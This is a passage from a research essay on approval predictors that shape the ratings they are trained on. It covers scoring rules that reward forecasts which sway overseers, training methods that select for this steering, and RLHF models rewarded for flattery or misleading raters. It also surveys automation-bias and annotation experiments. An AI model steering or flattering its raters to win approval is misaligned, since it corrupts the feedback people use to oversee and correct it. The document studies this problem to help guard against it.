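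Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation in yes/no forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that under every strictly proper rule, there are cases in which the only self-consistent forecast does not score best, even though the forecast only weakly influences the outcome. If the way outcomes respond to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, a best-scoring forecast that isn't at an extreme is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations with simple linear responses, errors often exceeded 5 to 10 percentage points.

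Developers can detect this kind of steering by comparing forecasts with the approval that follows, but here too the gap shrinks as people defer more. When unaided opinion is almost evenly split, a forecast of 100% is 10 points too high at $w = 0.8$ and 2.5 points too high at $w = 0.95$.

### Ratings on a scale

The incentive is weaker for numerical scores. If all overseers defer with the same fixed weight, raising the forecast raises every rating by the same amount and leaves the spread between overseers unchanged. No forecast makes the overseers more predictable than any other, so the best forecast is their average unaided rating.

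If overseers defer more to some forecasts than to others, a predictor can score better by overrating an answer, even though nobody designed the score to favour high ratings. Suppose overseers' unaided ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. They give a weight of 0.8 to forecasts of 7 or more, because a high score makes an answer look safe to approve, but only 0.3 to lower forecasts, which make them look for faults. A forecast of 5 matches the average rating exactly and has an expected squared error of 1.96. A forecast of 7 raises the average rating to 6.6 and has an expected squared error of only 0.32, because the overseers' ratings now vary much less.

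### Changing the score

One remedy is a scoring rule that rewards honesty even when forecasts influence outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is possible for yes/no forecasts, to any desired accuracy, if developers know a limit on how strongly outcomes respond to forecasts. These rules are awkward because they penalize a mistake at some probabilities vastly more than the same mistake at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily high accuracy.

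*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) also proves that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail. One of the two remedies it proposes is to score only an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the outcome probabilities it produces. In the table above, this removes the loss from split opinion, so 50% becomes the best forecast. Developers could estimate the squared gap by showing the same forecast to two overseers who judge independently, then multiplying the forecast's two errors. On average, the product equals $(q-a)^2$.

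The other solution is to make the forecast conditional on whatever it affects the outcome through. For example, an epidemiologist can forecast infections separately for each policy a government might adopt. The nearest equivalent for an approval predictor is to forecast what overseers would say unaided, which requires judgments from people who haven't seen the forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having predictors compete in a zero-sum game, though its experiments used only a toy environment.

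### When training rewards steering

The better score available from steering overseers matters only if training can find it. In the earlier example of evenly split overseers, a predictor that shows 60% produces 58% approval. Ordinary supervised training treats those judgments as fixed, so it moves the forecast down toward 58%, the value that fits them best, and further retraining moves it toward 50%. This training never compares the judgments received with those a different forecast would have produced.

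Reinforcement learning can make that comparison by trying different forecasts and rewarding each for its accuracy after overseers have seen it. A forecast of 60% loses 0.244, 70% loses 0.226 and 80% loses 0.196, so the predictor moves up toward 100%. With the same scoring rule and overseers, the two training methods push the predictor in opposite directions.

Oesterheld and colleagues analyze this difference mathematically. Under suitable conditions, training on each observed outcome moves the predictor toward a self-consistent forecast. Methods that estimate each forecast's expected score, including the forecast's effect on the outcome, move the predictor toward the forecast that scores best. Policy gradients and Q-learning, two common forms of reinforcement learning, can have this second effect, and so can a search over training settings that keeps the best-scoring one.

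Developers could also reward steering without reinforcement learning, through the way they choose between models. Suppose they compare a predictor that shows 50% with one that shows 100%. If they test both on overseers who see neither forecast, the losses are 0.25 and 0.50, so they keep the first. If they instead give each predictor its own group of overseers, who see its forecasts before judging, the losses are 0.25 and 0.10, so they keep the second, which is overconfident. A predictor that is overconfident by chance can be selected this way even if it doesn't plan anything or represent its effect on people.

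Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this kind of selection in simulations. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change an algorithm causes in its own input data. An incentive to cause this shift is *hidden* if the learner does not act on it, and *revealed* if the training method leads it to do so.

In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero. The best immediate prediction was zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number made the first less variable on the next round, so a worse prediction in one round reduced errors in the next. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost always predicted close to zero, as intended.

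Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often gave the worse prediction, which made later ones easier. The measure of performance had not changed, but selection favoured learners whose earlier predictions had made their present task easier.

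Besides selection between learners, the learning algorithm itself could cause steering. In another test, a learner could give up some immediate reward to get more on the next round, although its training was supposed to count only the immediate reward. Q-learning still learned to make this sacrifice in three of five runs. Because the learner usually repeated its previous action, it credited the current sacrifice with the benefit of the last one. Developers therefore can't rule out steering just by setting the training objective to count only immediate reward.

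A simulated news recommender gave similar results. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic and could also make them use the service more or less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change more, and both their interests and the mix of users changed sooner. Moving learners between copies of the environment largely removed the problem in the simpler tests, because a learner no longer benefited from changes it had made, but this did not work well in the recommender. Krueger and colleagues built the effect on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can exploit such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real people.

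### Language models and fixed datasets

A language model learning only to predict existing text cannot change that text, so it gains nothing by modelling the consequences of its predictions. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) makes this argument and reports evidence that further training changes this, since models trained to act as assistants recognised their own output and reacted to it. The finding is relevant because many approval predictors are built from language models, but recognising one's own text is much less than steering a human rater.

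*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train predictors without rewarding them for the effects of their outputs. This *consequence-invariant* training uses a fixed dataset, and developers may not choose between versions of the predictor based on each version's accuracy after deployment. The predictor can still forecast the effects its outputs would have.

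This rule would prevent rewarded steering, but errors could still persist. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add observations made after deployment to the dataset for a later training run, and those could include ratings that earlier forecasts had influenced. Their scheme stores most human statements as claims made by particular people, not as facts, so the 8 from the tax example would be recorded as a rater having given an 8. If the record also noted that she had seen a forecast of 8, the predictor could learn to discount her agreement. But Bengio and colleagues specify only what the conversion of statements into claims must achieve and don't supply a finished algorithm for it. Their safety proof also depends on assumptions about training that nobody has yet tested at scale.

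### When another system learns to please the predictor

In the third version of the loop, developers optimise an AI system against the predictor, and that system can learn to sway overseers even if the predictor's own training never rewarded steering. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in commercial use, reports that models predicting users' thumbs-up were unsuitable as direct training targets, partly because users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human approval can raise approval faster than correctness. However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of that result to software bugs and found no support for it after correcting one of the experiments.

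## Experiments on how far people follow wrong machine advice

The harm a loop can do depends on the deference weight $w$, which the worked examples set to 0.8 only for illustration. Psychologists have gathered evidence since the 1990s on how much people actually defer to machines, though they seldom express it as a weight. They give people advice from a machine, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how often people follow it.

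### A flight simulator and a review of clinical software

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch a set of gauges, and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

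Students without the aid overlooked an average of 0.18 of the six events that the aid missed, while students with it overlooked 2.44. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65%, although they could have seen the mistake by looking at the gauges or the map. On average they guessed that 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. Evidently people can underestimate a system's accuracy and still not check its instructions in a particular case.

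The aid still raised their overall score from 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. An employer who looked only at the totals would reasonably have kept it and might never have noticed the new errors.

*Automation bias*, a review of 74 studies from several fields by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so the deference it implies depends on how often people would have been wrong without the advice. If they would have been wrong 20% of the time, bad advice raises that to about 25%, which implies that they copy the advice 7% of the time and otherwise decide for themselves. If they would have been wrong half the time, the same increase implies that they copy it 26% of the time. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study that found a similar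 rate, with clinicians accepting a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases.

### Radiologists shown a wrong category

Some recent experiments with radiologists found much more deference than that. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. The screen showed a category that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. It was right for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

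The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The estimates in the last two columns are not from Dratsch and colleagues.

| Radiologists | Correct when advice was right | Correct when advice was wrong | Implied $w$ | Implied unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.60 | 49% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.57 | 57% |
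| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.37 | 72% |

The fall from 80% to 20% is not simply the damage done by wrong advice, because right advice may have raised the first figure. The radiologists never read the images without advice, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, noted in its account of the study. But a rough estimate of $w$ is possible. Suppose a radiologist copies the suggestion with probability $w$ and otherwise reads the image herself, getting it right with probability $p$. Her chance of being correct is

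$$w + (1-w)\,p \quad \text{with right advice, and} \quad (1-w)\,p \quad \text{with wrong advice.}$$

The difference between the two is $w$, and dividing the second by $1-w$ gives $p$. The calculation assumes that both sets of images were equally hard and that radiologists copied right and wrong suggestions equally often. If right advice hadn't helped the inexperienced group, they would have been about 80% accurate unaided, and would have had to copy three-quarters of the wrong suggestions to score 19.8%.

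In the earlier model of approve/reject verdicts, retraining never overturns a verdict if $w$ is above one half. The same holds for a scale with several categories if developers train on the most common answer. On these estimates, a predictor retrained on ratings from either of the less experienced groups would usually keep its wrong category, while one retrained on ratings from the very experienced group might or might not.

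Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested 92 radiologists on 15 mammograms. The AI's suggestions were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. Although the radiologists had to click a button to see each suggestion, their diagnoses followed both the right and the wrong ones. Some also saw a heatmap of the suspicious area or a list of the features behind the suggestion, and others first watched a video about the strengths or weaknesses of medical AI. None of this did much to reduce the influence of wrong advice.

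People can also make mistakes because a system flags nothing, as the students did in the flight simulator. The radiology news site AuntMinnie describes a test of this in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When the AI missed cancers, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also spent less time looking at the cancers, so at least part of the drop came from searching less rather than from seeing the tumour and deferring to the AI.

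### How much expertise protects

In the mammogram experiment, even the veterans, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, got fewer than half of the images right when the advice was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) found something quite different with brain scans. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 scans. Each read every scan twice, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

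Without the software, the three least experienced readers called the spots it falsely flagged "certainly" free of an aneurysm 63% of the time. With it, that fell to 23%, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the false alarms instead of 9. The rate of "certainly" ratings fell from 60% to 47% for the three moderately experienced readers, which could be due to chance, and stayed at 63% for the three most experienced.

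The least experienced readers also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their tendency to defer produced both this gain and their errors when the software was wrong, so training them not to defer might remove the gain along with the errors.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar split among 20 radiology residents. The residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a wrong estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. Residents in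 their last two years, all of whom had finished a breast-imaging rotation, barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The subtraction used for the mammogram experiment gives a $w$ of 0.32 for the juniors and 0.01 for the seniors.

The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The seniors' median rating was 5 for the sensible estimates and 1 for the wrong ones. The juniors' medians were 4 and 3, so they were somewhat suspicious of the wrong estimates but often followed them anyway. Training people about AI may not prevent this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, includes a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

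The experts resisted the wrong advice in two of these studies but not in the third. This may be due to chance, because Kim and colleagues had only three readers at each level and Dratsch and colleagues had only five veterans. The tasks also differed. When a false alarm marks a spot on a brain scan, a specialist can look there and recognise a harmless loop in the vessel. The residents' wrong estimates were so far off that a well-trained reader could hardly miss them. A mammogram's BI-RADS category is a matter of degree, and the neighbouring category may look defensible even to someone with 15 years' experience. If this difference explains the results, expertise protects people mainly when it lets them see quickly that the advice is wrong. Rating a chatbot's answer will often be closer to the mammogram task, since few people could say with confidence why an answer deserves a 6 and not a 7.

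### The cost of checking

One assumption in the earlier models was that people rely on a forecast most when they find an item hard to judge. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) provides direct evidence for this. Three radiologists examined mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. They read the images first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with a commercial AI system's scores on screen.

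Without AI, the radiologists caught 307 of the 379 cancers and recalled 124 healthy women for further tests. With AI, they caught 284 cancers and recalled 53 healthy women. The AI alone would have flagged 261 cancers and 15 healthy women. The radiologists' results moved half of the way toward the AI's on cancers and about two-thirds of the way on false alarms. These figures suggest a deference weight $w$ of between 0.5 and 0.65 for the task as a whole, but they don't give the weight for any single decision.

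Radiologists deferred to the AI more often when their own suspicion was mild or the abnormality was subtle. After seeing the AI's score, they dropped a mild suspicion 30% of the time in one reading position and 48% in the other, but a stronger one at most 10% of the time. In both positions, they dropped their suspicion on 8% of images with calcifications, which are fairly conspicuous, but on 29% and 17% of images with a subtle distortion of the tissue. About two-thirds of these changes were correct because the woman was healthy. In the rest, the radiologist dismissed a cancer she had noticed.

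Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how the effort of checking affects online annotation workers. Each of the 2,784 participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors by hand. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the accounting rules to spot.

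Nobody did the task without suggestions, so participants may have missed some of those errors because they didn't know the rules, rather than because they deferred to the suggestions. They might have chosen the same wrong figures on their own. In either case, the training data would contain wrong figures that a human had approved.

Beck and colleagues also varied the effort of disagreeing. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, and the others also had to enter the right one. The extra step led people to accept more wrong figures but also to overturn fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy didn't fall (68%, against 66% without the extra step). Effort thus moved people toward the suggestion whether or not it was right, which is what a higher $w$ means. Disagreeing also takes more effort for the tax rater from the first section, who can accept the 8 with one click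 but has to look up a deadline to give a 3.

The knapsack experiment by Sühr and colleagues fits this pattern as the opposite case, since checking a suggestion took almost no effort and bad suggestions did little harm.

### Attitudes, first impressions and responsibility

About 1,200 of the participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This is a correlation, and it also depends on how good the advice was. In the seven tables that counted, four of the suggested figures were wrong, which gave sceptical participants an advantage. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so they might have been less accurate than the others if the aid had been right nine times in ten.

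The evidence on early reliability is mixed. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues showed five correct detections to build trust, but neither tested what would have happened without them. Beck and colleagues tested the effect by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and found no meaningful difference in how people treated the next seven. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Beck's participants may have seen too few figures at the start to form an impression, or they may have arrived with firm views about AI. An overseer who works with the same predictor for months will have far more experience of it than the participants in any of these studies.

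Goddard and colleagues list making people feel responsible for a decision as one remedy. In the flight simulator, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Dratsch also recommends accountability in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). But it matters what people are accountable for. Two of the radiologists who looked for aneurysms said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Once a machine's warning is on file, ignoring it is riskier for the doctor than obeying it. A company that penalises raters for departing from the predicted score would create the same pressure.

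In the one experiment here that tried paying for accuracy, Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but accuracy did not improve.

### When people ignore good advice

Other studies have found too little deference. Sánchez's review describes a randomized trial in which physicians worked through diagnostic cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. If the physicians had taken a weighted average of their own answers and the model's, a gain of 2 points out of a possible 18 would imply a $w$ of about 0.1. They may have rejected good answers, but they also had to write their own prompts, so some may never have seen the answers behind the model's 92% score.

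Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015, cited by Beck and colleagues) found that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues discuss other possible causes of under-reliance, including professionals' sense of status and having no way to tell why a suggestion is right. They also note that experts may reject algorithms because they feel strongly accountable for their own decisions. Expertise can therefore lead people to reject good advice as well as bad.

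Some evidence also casts doubt on whether people follow machines more readily than they follow other people. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, an article on administrative law, describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants received numerical predictions about teachers. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the third experiment the participants were civil servants, and they followed the algorithm less. These results do not show that people resist advice.

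*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

A team can be less accurate than its AI only if people reject more of the AI's right answers than they correct wrong ones. So in those experiments under-reliance lowered accuracy more than over-reliance did. This is compatible with the radiology results. Someone who can't tell which suggestions to trust can follow a third of the wrong ones and reject a third of the right ones, and no single $w$ describes her well.

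However, the two mistakes have different consequences when the predictor is retrained on the ratings. A rater who ignores a good forecast still contributes her own judgment. If she is a worse judge than the predictor, retraining will make it less accurate, but her ratings can still correct its mistakes, which copied ratings cannot do.

### From known answers to approval predictors

All of these experiments had an answer key, which the researchers needed to identify wrong advice. Approval predictors are often used on tasks with no answer key, and they learn from the people they advise. None of the experiments tested advice from a model trained on the recipients' own past judgments, so what follows is mostly inference.

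People should defer more where the lack of an answer key makes checking harder. The mammogram readers deferred most on faint signs, and a false claim in a long, fluent answer is at least as hard to spot. The effect on questions of taste is less clear. A rater knows best which of two poems she prefers, so she might ignore a forecast of her choice, but nothing in the poems can show her that the forecast is wrong. The users in Cosley and colleagues' recommender experiments, who were also judging by taste, did shift their ratings toward inaccurate predictions.

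Training a model on raters' own judgments should make its errors harder for them to notice. The senior residents rejected wrong estimates because those estimates clashed with what they had just read. An approval predictor picks up its raters' habits, such as the preference for fluent answers in the tax example, so its wrong scores will tend to agree with a rater's first impression and give her no reason to look further. Experiments with planted errors, which are unrelated to the rater's habits, probably underestimate how often people would accept a predictor's errors.

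But some of that agreement wouldn't be deference. If the rater would have given the fluent answer an 8 anyway, the forecast hasn't changed her judgment, and hiding it wouldn't help. The forecast does harm when she would have checked the date without it but now doesn't. To tell these cases apart, an experiment would need some raters to judge the same answers without the forecast, as Kim and colleagues did with their scans.

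The error rate also matters. Wrong advice made up 30% of the main set in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues kept theirs to 27% because more errors might have destroyed trust. A predictor in commercial use may be wrong far less often, so people would have fewer chances to catch its errors and more reason to stop checking. The flight-simulator aid was the most reliable of the deliberately faulty systems, with 12 failures in 100 events, and students followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions even though accurate gauges were clearly visible. These experiments are only loosely comparable because their participants and tasks were so different.

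Raters who know that a score only predicts what people like them will say may see no reason to defer to it. But they might equally treat it as their colleagues' opinion and conform to it.

People's unaided judgment could also change over time. Sánchez reports a study of colonoscopy in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study compared the periods before and after AI was introduced, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI did cause it, a single-afternoon experiment could measure $w$ correctly and still miss the decline in the judgment that retraining is supposed to recover.

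## Experiments in which annotators see a model's suggested labels

Several recent studies have measured how a model's suggestions change annotators' labels, whereas the experiments on wrong machine advice counted mistaken decisions. Most of the recent studies use subjective tasks with no answer key, so they compare labels made with and without suggestions.

### Themes in recorded conversations

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to label quotations from recorded community conversations. In the main dataset, New Yorkers discussed the pandemic and their decisions about vaccination. Annotators had 20 labels for these quotations, such as "Family & Friends" for a relative's influence on a health decision. A second dataset came from conversations in Boston. Each dataset had 200 quotations, and five people labelled each quotation. The researchers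 preregistered their hypotheses. They reported 410 annotators in the preprint and 350 in the published abstract.

Some annotators worked without suggestions. Others saw the labels GPT-4 had picked for the quotation, shown as text below it, as text marked "from AI", or as options already highlighted on the form. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels for the New York quotations that enough of the five annotators also applied. The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions.

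| Annotators who had to apply the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Annotators were unanimous most often (38%) when GPT-4's labels were already highlighted. They still accepted suggestions that were marked as coming from AI.

A majority vote among five annotators magnifies the effect of the model's suggestions on each one. Suppose each annotator has a 40% chance of applying a certain label unaided. At least three of the five will then apply it 32% of the time. If the model suggests that label and they each copy the suggestion half of the time ($w = 0.5$), each annotator's chance of applying it rises to 70%, but the chance of a majority rises to 84%. Schroeder and colleagues do not estimate a deference weight. Their percentages fit any value from about 0.25 to 0.7, because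 they don't report how often only one or two people applied a label.

A developer who graded GPT-4 against these labels would get very different results depending on which annotators had made them. The usual grade for such a task is the *F1 score*, which combines precision $P$, the share of the model's labels that are in the reference set, with recall $R$, the share of the reference labels that the model found:

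$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-4's labels averaged a score of 0.47 out of 1 against the majority labels of unaided annotators. The same labels averaged 0.79 against the majority labels of annotators who had seen them as text suggestions. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its own suggestions. Scores rose most where unaided annotators and the model had disagreed. GPT-4's score on trust in community organisations rose from 0.28 to 0.82, while its score on hopes for life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81.

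Suggestions can also change what a study concludes about its subject. Without suggestions, majorities of annotators found only four quotations in which a speaker based a health decision on data, making it the rarest of three personal motives. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, majorities found 19, the same number as for the wish to get back to normal. GPT-4 had applied the label to only 12 quotations, so annotators must also have applied it where the model hadn't. Seeing the label suggested for some quotations may have led them to use it more freely on others. That would be an early sign that people were adopting the model's standard, not just copying its labels.

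Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quotation compared with 54 seconds unaided, though the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted annotators reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, and they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than unaided annotators. A manager who looked at confidence, attention and agreement would see no warning sign and might well conclude that the labels had improved.

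### Agreement after a shared suggestion

When nobody knows the right answer, developers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, reasoning that people who work separately seldom make the same mistake. This reasoning fails when annotators see the same suggested labels, because they can all copy the same mistakes.

Suppose two annotators answer yes/no questions, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 58% of the questions, and an answer they agree on is right 84% of the time. Suppose they then see the answers of a model that is also right 70% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to theirs, and each copies it on 60% of the questions. Each annotator is still right 70% of the time, but they now agree on 73% of the questions, and an answer they agree on is right only 77% of the time.

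In pre-annotation, people correct a model's labels instead of starting from scratch. Beck and colleagues warn that many favourable studies of this method measured quality by agreement. They also cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, who found that errors were more systematic after pre-annotation and more random when people worked alone. A developer can outvote random errors by hiring more annotators, but the extra annotators will tend to repeat the systematic ones.

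In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) had eighteen volunteers divide videos, including surveillance footage, into segments and mark each segment as normal or abnormal. For half of their videos, the volunteers started from segments that a model had proposed. The suggestions cut the average time by 23% and raised agreement between annotators from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 means identical labels and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

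To check whether annotators accepted wrong suggestions, the researchers compared each person's labels with the consensus for that video. Assisted and unassisted annotators matched it about equally well, at 0.64 and 0.63, and the researchers concluded that suggestions did not distort people's judgment. However, each consensus pooled three assisted annotators with three unassisted ones. If the assisted three all moved toward the model while the others disagreed with one another, the consensus would have moved toward it too. A consensus of only unassisted annotators would have been a fairer test. The study's 2026 version, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, more cautiously reports only that it observed no large overall shift away from the human consensus.

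### Experts who start from a model's list

The crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment had no special knowledge of the conversations they labelled. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with four experts on international policy, who analysed interviews about AI policy in India.

In the first stage, the experts listed the topics the interviews covered. Two of them worked from the transcripts alone, found 14 and 21 topics, and combined these into a list of 27. The other two also received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4. They found 14 and 12 topics, most of them from the model's list, and ended with a list of 12. They mostly merged and deleted the model's topics and seldom added their own.

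All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these did not appear in GPT-4's list in any form: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. These topics took up little of the interviews, but the experts firmly defended including policing and surveillance when discussing the final list. If all four had started from the model's list, they might never have noticed that this topic was missing. People correcting a list tend to focus on what is on it, so omissions are especially likely to enter the data as if a person had approved them.

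In the second stage, the experts assigned the 20 topics to paragraphs of new interviews. Each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, averaged 44% without suggestions and 72% with them. It was higher with suggestions for every expert and every interview. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, so a company would have a strong reason to keep them. The experiment was very small, though, and no expert labelled the same interview both ways, so differences between experts could explain some of the gap on any single interview.

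### Secretly swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold the kind of preferences used to train reward models. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices afterwards. For four of the pairs, the page asking for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that called it the one they had picked.

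The raters noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. In 21% of cases, they justified the answer they had rejected by citing details from it. In another 35%, their explanation fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered what they had liked without noticing the swap. The remaining explanations were mostly too vague to match to either answer.

This experiment tested whether raters' preferences were stable, not whether raters deferred to a model, since they never saw a model's suggested label. They had already made their choices, so missing a swap did not make any recorded label wrong. The sample was small, and the page showed only one answer, whereas professional platforms often keep both in view. Even so, raters who don't notice that their choice has been replaced seem unlikely to notice that a displayed score has influenced it.

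Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no settled preference, especially on questions of value, and form one from whatever comes to mind at the time. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Their argument complicates the earlier models of the loop, which treated a rater's unaided judgment as fixed and recoverable through retraining. If a rater forms her view while looking at the screen, she may base it partly on the predicted score, and there may be no earlier view to recover.

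Replacing the raters with language models would create other problems. Wu tested 13 models as judges and found that the median model abandoned its choice 91% of the time when a user said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how much wrong labels damage reward models by training them on 160,800 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset after flipping a random share of the human choices. He measured the average gap between the scores the models gave to preferred and rejected answers, which shows how strongly a reward model can steer another system's training. For a small model, the gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and for a larger one, it halved at 33%.

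The usual test, agreement with human choices, showed little of the loss. For the small model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley–Terry model explains the difference. If answer A leads by two points, the model predicts that 88% of raters will prefer it. If a fifth of the labels are then flipped at random, A wins only 73% of the recorded choices, which corresponds to a lead of one point. The lead has halved, but A is still ahead, so a test that checks only which answer is ahead won't detect the change.

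Wu measured accuracy against test labels he had left unchanged. If a company's raters saw the predictor's forecasts for test pairs as well, even the small fall in accuracy might not appear.

He also checked how well the damaged models chose among answers. For each of 200 prompts, another model wrote 64 answers, and each damaged reward model picked the one it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then judged the picks. When half the training labels were wrong, the picks were no better than random, but the damaged model's scores for them still rose as it had more answers to choose from. A developer who watched only those scores would think the system was improving.

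Random flips are a mild case because real errors tend to cluster. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, both reward models lost almost all of their signal, but flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This would make the feedback loop worse if people defer most when they are unsure, as the radiologists did with faint abnormalities.

The experiment is a limited guide to deference because it flipped labels at random, whereas annotators who copy a predictor's forecasts would shift labels toward its existing predictions. The reward models were also much smaller than those in commercial use, and label errors may affect larger ones less. The original labels were themselves noisy, since Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the annotators on only about 63% of pairs.

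### Did the suggestions improve the labels?

Annotators would also move toward a model's labels if the model were right and they learned from it. Schroeder and colleagues used the majority label from unaided crowdworkers as their standard, but those crowdworkers agreed with one another only weakly to moderately on this task, and GPT-4 may have spotted themes they missed.

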